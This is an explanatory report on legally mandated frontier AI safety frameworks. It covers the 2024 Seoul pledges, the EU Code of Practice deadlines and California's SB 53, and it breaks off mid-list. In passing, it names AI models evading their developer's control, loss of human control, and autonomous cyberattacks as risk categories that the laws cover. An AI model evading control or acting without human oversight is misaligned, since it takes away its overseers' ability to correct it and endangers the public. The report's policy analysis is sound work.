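# Legally mandated frontier safety frameworks: the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

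## What frontier safety frameworks are and what companies pledged in Seoul

A frontier safety framework is a document that explains how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a non-binding pledge to each publish one. European Union law has required such documents from some developers since August 2025, and Californian law has done so since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will add its own requirement in January 2027.

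*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists seven names for these documents, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". It treats them all as one kind of corporate policy, in which a company describes how it manages risk and argues that its methods keep the risk acceptable. Two of the names now have a legal meaning. California and New York require a "frontier AI framework", and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must write a "Safety and Security Framework".

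### A threshold and the safeguard it triggers

Most frameworks rest on a promise that the company will have specified protections in place if a model proves able to do a specified dangerous thing. Companies usually call the dangerous ability a capability threshold.

Under OpenAI's rule for biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the High level if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with basic training in a relevant subject, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the same person could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also apply suitable security controls during development, since a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gets round any filter on the public product. A higher level, Critical, covers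 a model that could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one when connected to the right equipment. A Critical model must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, reproduces the wording.

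Testing whether a model has crossed such a threshold is harder than defining one. Anthropic has a similar threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the version that METR's March 2025 edition excerpts, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full use of the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. This comparison requires a good deal of judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

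A complete framework needs more than thresholds. Stelling and colleagues assess frameworks against criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They look for a stated limit on the risk the company will accept, a method for finding dangers nobody has listed yet, and a clear account of who makes decisions and who checks them. They also expect a commitment to pause development or deployment if the company cannot provide the level of protection the threshold requires.

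Companies also have to decide when to test. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that under Google DeepMind's first framework, the company would re-evaluate a model every time the computing power used in training grew six-fold, or after three months of fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). Training computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the total roughly indicates how powerful the model is likely to be. Under DeepMind's rule, a developer that had tested a model at 10^24 FLOP would test again at 6 × 10^24 and at 3.6 × 10^25. Lawmakers later used the same unit to decide which developers their rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, while the California and New York laws start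 at ten times that, 10^26.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The British government was then preparing the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, collects the answers of seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of the areas, such as the marking of AI-generated material, had little to do with catastrophe. The first, "responsible capability scaling", was in essence a request for a framework, a plan for managing dangers that a company's models do not yet pose but might as they grow more capable.

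Answering the British government's request was a much smaller step than adopting a framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework in September 2024. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft were not among them, though they had all answered the request almost a year earlier.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind announced the first version of its own framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), four days before the Seoul summit opened. Three developers therefore already had frameworks when governments asked the wider industry to adopt them.

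The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies that made them. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

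### What the companies promised

The central promise was that each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit in the series, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. That gave the companies just under nine months. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as the governments first issued it.

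The companies made eight commitments. Under the first four, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It then describes how it will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one anyway. The fourth commitment includes the strongest pledge: "in the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Under the other four, the companies agreed to invest in better methods, assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on their progress, and explain how outsiders are involved in checking them.

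Many of these commitments gave companies discretion. A company could withhold from the public anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, although it was still supposed to share such details with its home government "as appropriate". It had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others took part in assessing its models, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. The commitments defined "frontier AI" as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but gave no test score or FLOP figure, so each signatory judged for itself whether it had any such models.

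The commitments were voluntary by their own terms. The text sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or breaks its own framework, and it assigns no government or other body to check. A company that changed its approach was supposed to publish an update explaining why, but nobody had the power to require one.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

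### Who published, and when

Two American firms, Magic and Nvidia, and two Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, later joined the original sixteen signatories. The UK government added them to the list on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all among the twenty signatories.

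| Company | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 |
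| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 20 February 2025 (date on the draft) |

Most of the exact dates come from *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change these documents over time. The months for Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. The xAI date comes from the file name of the draft METR linked to, and may be the date of a later copy rather than of the company's first release.

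Five of the twelve frameworks appeared before August 2024, none in the next six months, and then seven in a single month. Meta, G42 and Amazon published theirs in the two weeks before the summit opened. Microsoft and Cohere may have done so too, but they dated their documents only "February 2025", so between three and five first frameworks appeared in that fortnight. Nvidia published its framework six days after the summit closed.

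Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had frameworks. Google DeepMind issued a revised version on 4 February, which Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) connected to the gathering in Paris the following week. OpenAI did not publish a new version, but on 7 February OpenAI (2025) presented its December 2023 framework as in line with its Seoul commitments and promised an update later in the year.

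There is fairly strong evidence that the pledge caused this rush. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) explicitly traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the week before the summit, predicted several more such documents within days, as companies "try to look like they're meeting the Seoul summit commitments". The criticism has some force, because a document written to meet a deadline may contain little.

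Eight signatories had not published a frontier safety framework. METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR mentioned both documents in a footnote but left them out of its list of twelve.

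METR's December 2025 edition still lists the same twelve companies. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) again found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese ones. However, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, appears to credit one of the three, Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), with a published framework. The voluntary pledges also don't cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, which never signed.

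Counting published frameworks also makes the companies' compliance look somewhat better than it was. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet some part of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks down the same results: six companies had complied in full, four in part, and six had fallen short. METR's list includes ten of the original sixteen, which matches the total of six full and four partial compliers if the partial compliers published incomplete frameworks.

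In its comparison of the companies' documents as of March 2025, METR found no capability thresholds in those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, although setting thresholds was the second of the Seoul commitments. More companies left out conditions for holding back a dangerous model, which they had also pledged to do. METR found no conditions for halting deployment in the documents from Magic, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia, and none for halting development in those from Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three elements. This is a generous test, because METR recorded whether a passage on each subject existed and did not grade how firm it was. METR is also not a wholly detached judge, since it had promoted the idea of these frameworks from the beginning, and Amazon thanks METR in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for providing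 comments.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which comes close to grading their firmness. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The companies tended to write of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without defining the words in measurable terms, though the Seoul text had specified that it should be possible to tell whether a model had breached a threshold. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria are demanding for such a young field. But vagueness about risk tolerance matters more than most, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has exceeded a limit it never defined.

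### From pledge to statute

Some supporters of the Seoul commitments saw them from the start as a first step towards regulation. In the announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. The Paris deadline then showed that a company could ignore the pledge with no consequence beyond a bad grade from a watchdog. Companies that did publish a voluntary policy could still rewrite it whenever they liked. By July 2026 an expert panel had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

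Legislators were at work before the deadline passed, so disappointment with the pledges cannot be the whole explanation. The EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that summer. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept the duty to publish a framework and follow it.

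## How the EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for a framework

European Union law requires frontier safety frameworks indirectly. The AI Act obliges companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it does not require them to write a framework. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code also sets the deadlines for finishing a framework, so a company that has not signed has no fixed date to meet.

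### The Act, the Code and the route for companies that do not sign

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. These providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

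Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a class that normally starts at 10^25 FLOP, have further duties. In mid-2025 the class included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of such models. Article 55, reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires them to test the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) and protect the models against cyberattack. Article 55 does not mention a framework or set a date for one.

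The Code supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is only for providers whose models pose systemic risk, and its first commitment is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework.

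On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. It does not promise them protection from enforcement. The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require the regulator to treat a company as compliant until the regulator could show otherwise. A company gets one only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request.

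A company may also decline to sign, but it must then "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The company would probably still need something like a framework, since it has to explain how it assesses and mitigates risk. But it can choose the document's form and contents, and none of the Code's deadlines apply to it.

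### What signatories must write

A Safety and Security Framework sets out how a company will manage systemic risks across all its models. Much of the required content resembles the Seoul commitments but leaves the company less discretion. The company must define risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in voluntary policies, and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code makes tiers compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For any other systemic risk, the company may use a different test if tiers are unsuitable.

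The Code requires some contents that the Seoul text does not. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must give its assumptions. It must also identify the "trigger points" during development at which it will run quick, often automated, tests between full assessments.

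The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, lists four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. One condition is that the senior executive who monitors the work does not also run research or product development, where the risks arise.

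The Code's rule on when to stop is also stricter than that of the Seoul commitments, which reserved stopping for extreme cases. A signatory of the safety chapter may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for errors in its tests. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding, and it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary.

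A second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, covers an individual model. It contains the company's test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable. Signatories must also report serious incidents within a set time after learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

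Despite this detail, each company still writes its own tiers and definition of acceptable risk. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. It adds that nobody compels companies to disclose, as decisions, what they mean by "safe" or when they choose to stop testing. The second complaint is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and must keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks. The first is stronger, because although the AI Office can challenge a company's justification for its tiers, the Code gives it no common scale for comparing tiers across companies.

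### The timetable, step by step

The first deadline depends on computing power. Under the current form of Article 52, given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so many will have to notify before the model reaches the threshold. A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give a model this classification on its own initiative.

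The Code sets the remaining deadlines. The signatory must have "confirmed" its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A framework is confirmed once it has the approvals that the signatory's own governance procedures require. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirmation.

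A company must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before releasing the model, whichever comes first. The two-week limit comes first only when the company releases the model less than six weeks after notifying. Training a frontier model and preparing it for release usually takes longer than that, so the four-week limit will normally set the deadline.

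The release deadline also applies to a model that a company offers only inside its own products. A company that builds a model into a chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has placed the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Suppose a company called Larkfield has signed the Code. On Monday 1 March 2027, it settles on a training plan for its first model above 10^25 FLOP. It takes all the time the Code allows at each step and releases the model on Wednesday 1 September.

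| Step | Period | Source | Larkfield's last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | AI Act | 15 March 2027 |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification | Code | 12 April 2027 |
| Give the framework to the AI Office | Five business days after confirmation | Code | 19 April 2027 |
| Give the Model Report to the AI Office | By the time of release | Code | 1 September 2027 |
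| Update the Model Report | Every six months, for the company's most capable models | Code | 1 March 2028 |
| Assess the framework | Every 12 months after release | Code | 1 September 2028 |

Larkfield has to finish its framework about twenty weeks before the public can use the model. If it worked much faster and released the model on 20 April 2027, the other limit would come first, and Larkfield would have to confirm the framework by 6 April. The AI Office would have the document by 13 April, a week before release. The office does not have to approve the framework, and the Code does not make Larkfield wait for a response.

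The dates for the Model Report are more flexible. If the AI Office considers Larkfield to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. It can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

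In its yearly review, the company assesses whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the framework. It records any breaches and the reasons for them. It must carry out the review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident. The Code requires the company to give the AI Office every updated framework, but does not expressly require it to hand over the review.

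If a review leads to a new framework, the company must add a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The rule doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework, but the company must explain the change to a regulator, which it never had to do with a voluntary policy.

These rules give each signatory its own deadline, which depends on when it trains and releases its models. A company with a confirmed framework can go on using it for later models, as long as it keeps the framework up to date. The EU timetable therefore gives no reason to expect a rush like the one before the Paris summit, when every company was working towards the same date.

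### The regulator gets the framework, and the public may get a summary

Measure 10.2 of the Code covers publication separately from the deadlines in the table. Its requirement is much weaker and sets no date. Signatories must publish a summarised version of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company does not have to publish at all if all its models qualify as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model under the Code's criteria.

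The condition of necessity leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Measure 10.2 does not say who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company presumably makes the first judgement and the AI Office can dispute it. The wording allows a company to argue that the AI Office already has the full text and that a public summary would reduce no risk. It also allows critics to reply that outside researchers often find weaknesses that a company and its regulator have missed, so publication is part of assessing the risk.

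A signatory may therefore comply with the Code without the public seeing its framework. Mistral AI signed the Code and has no public framework, but this does not show that it has broken its commitments. Outsiders also cannot simply ask the AI Office for a copy, because the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover what companies submit. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list would show which companies have duties under Article 55, but not how they are meeting them.

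There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because companies can be more candid in a confidential document and the AI Office sees details that they would cut from a public one. But outsiders cannot read the changelogs or score the frameworks against common criteria, as Stelling and colleagues did with the voluntary ones. The law's effect on timing is also harder to measure, because a company may publish a framework months after submitting it, or never.

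Some companies will publish a full framework anyway, by choice or because another law requires it. One document can serve several purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code but also on California's SB 53 and existing company policies.

### When the duties apply, and what a breach can cost

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that released a new model from that day had to comply, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

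The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher one for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds documents or gives misleading information, refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested.

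Article 101 does not list missing one of the Code's deadlines as a ground for a fine, so on its wording the Commission could not fine a signatory merely for confirming its framework a week late. It would have to show that the company had also infringed the Act, for instance by failing to assess systemic risks as Article 55 requires. The two-week limit for notification is different because it is in the Act itself. The Code can still affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account. When the Commission confirmed the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

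The Commission's investigative powers may worry companies as much as the fines. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have, including the weights and source code, in order to evaluate it. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a breach on first examination and sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's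 first requests for information*.

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI just before enforcement began. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, and it left the articles on notification, systemic risk and fines unchanged.

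The amendments did make two smaller changes that affect companies with frameworks. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The AI Office also gained exclusive supervision of many of the AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so it will often oversee both the model and the product that people use.

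### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI. At least one company, Accexible, was on an earlier Commission list but is not on the later one.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code and had made the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
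| Signed the whole Code but had not made the Seoul commitments | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many frameworks exist. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to only a small number of providers, and many signatories are smaller firms that have probably never trained a model with 10^25 FLOP.

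xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began to apply. The company said that it "supports AI safety", as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) and The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. It objected to other parts of the Act and the Code, which it said would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice makes no difference to its framework, which has the same contents and deadlines as any other signatory's. For transparency and copyright, xAI must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

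Meta had refused to sign two weeks earlier. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second objection has some basis, since the Act contains neither the four-week deadline nor the list of contents for a framework. But the Code is optional, and Meta remains subject to the Act. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must notify the Commission by the same two-week deadline as other developers, and then persuade it that Meta's own methods are adequate. According to Bertuzzi, the United States government also criticised the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

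Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine have signed at least the safety chapter, including xAI. The eleven that have not signed include Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and all the Chinese companies in the group. They have duties under Article 55 only if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

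## What California's SB 53 requires companies to publish, and when

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework on their websites. They must follow the framework and give reasons for any material change. Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 is compulsory and always requires the framework to be public.

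### "Trust but verify", and what the legislature cut

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of academics and policy experts to advise on a replacement. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025 and described its approach as "trust but verify".

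Under this approach, the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they know most about their models. But it requires them to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them, and gives officials ways to check. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. Compulsory disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence legislators can use later. The 2025 report also drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

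Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, based SB 53 on these recommendations, but legislators removed much of the verification it required before passing it. To satisfy opponents, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed yearly outside audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee had explained that summer that the July version postponed the audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

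The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September 2025. The Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Which companies the law covered on its first day

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections 22757.10 onward to the state's Business and Professions Code. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework.

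Published counts of the companies affected range from zero to eight, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives both figures. It reports that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but also that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The first claim is wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, had already passed the threshold. The second claim seems to come from reading the revenue test as sufficient on its own, but a company has to meet both tests. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) is more accurate. It reported that outside analysts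 put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross it soon.

Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, training time or test scores. The table combines Epoch AI's list of large models from about mid-2025 with its later figure for Grok 4.

| Developer | Largest training runs with an estimate (FLOP) | Covered on 1 January 2026? |
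|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes, by its own account |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Very probably, given its later statements |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25; no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | Unclear |
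| Microsoft, Amazon | No model on the list | Unclear |

xAI is the clearest case because both its models were more than four times over the threshold. It had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and the statute counts affiliates' revenue, so it would probably not have fallen below the revenue cutoff. The company took no public position on the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

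Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic crossed it. Anthropic removed the doubt in December 2025, when it announced a compliance framework written for SB 53 and said it had endorsed the law because "frontier AI developers like ourselves" should be transparent about catastrophic risks.

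OpenAI's position is a little less certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as smaller than Grok 4, so it could be on either side of the threshold. However, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was complying with SB 53, when it disputed a watchdog's allegation reported by Fortune (2026). In May, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its frontier AI framework under the law (OpenAI, 2026). Neither statement proves that the law covered OpenAI on 1 January, but it would be odd if the company had crossed the threshold only in the following weeks.

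The law therefore covered at least three developers on its first day, if OpenAI is included. It probably also covered Google, which has as much computing power as any of them. The estimates for the others are too old to rule them out, since any of them could have begun a larger training run in the second half of 2025 without announcing it. A company that publishes a document under SB 53 indicates that it considers itself covered.

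The number will grow even if the law does not change. Epoch AI's central projection was about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about thirty by the start of 2027. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the definitions cover, which they mostly can't do now. The department can only advise, so any change would need a new law.

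### What a framework must describe

A frontier AI framework deals with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines quite narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause property damage above $1 billion. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
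- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "without meaningful human oversight" mean that if criminals closely directed a model in an attack on a power grid, the harm could exceed $1 billion and still not count as a catastrophic risk under the statute. The EU Code's cyberattack category has no such limit, and the Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

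The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

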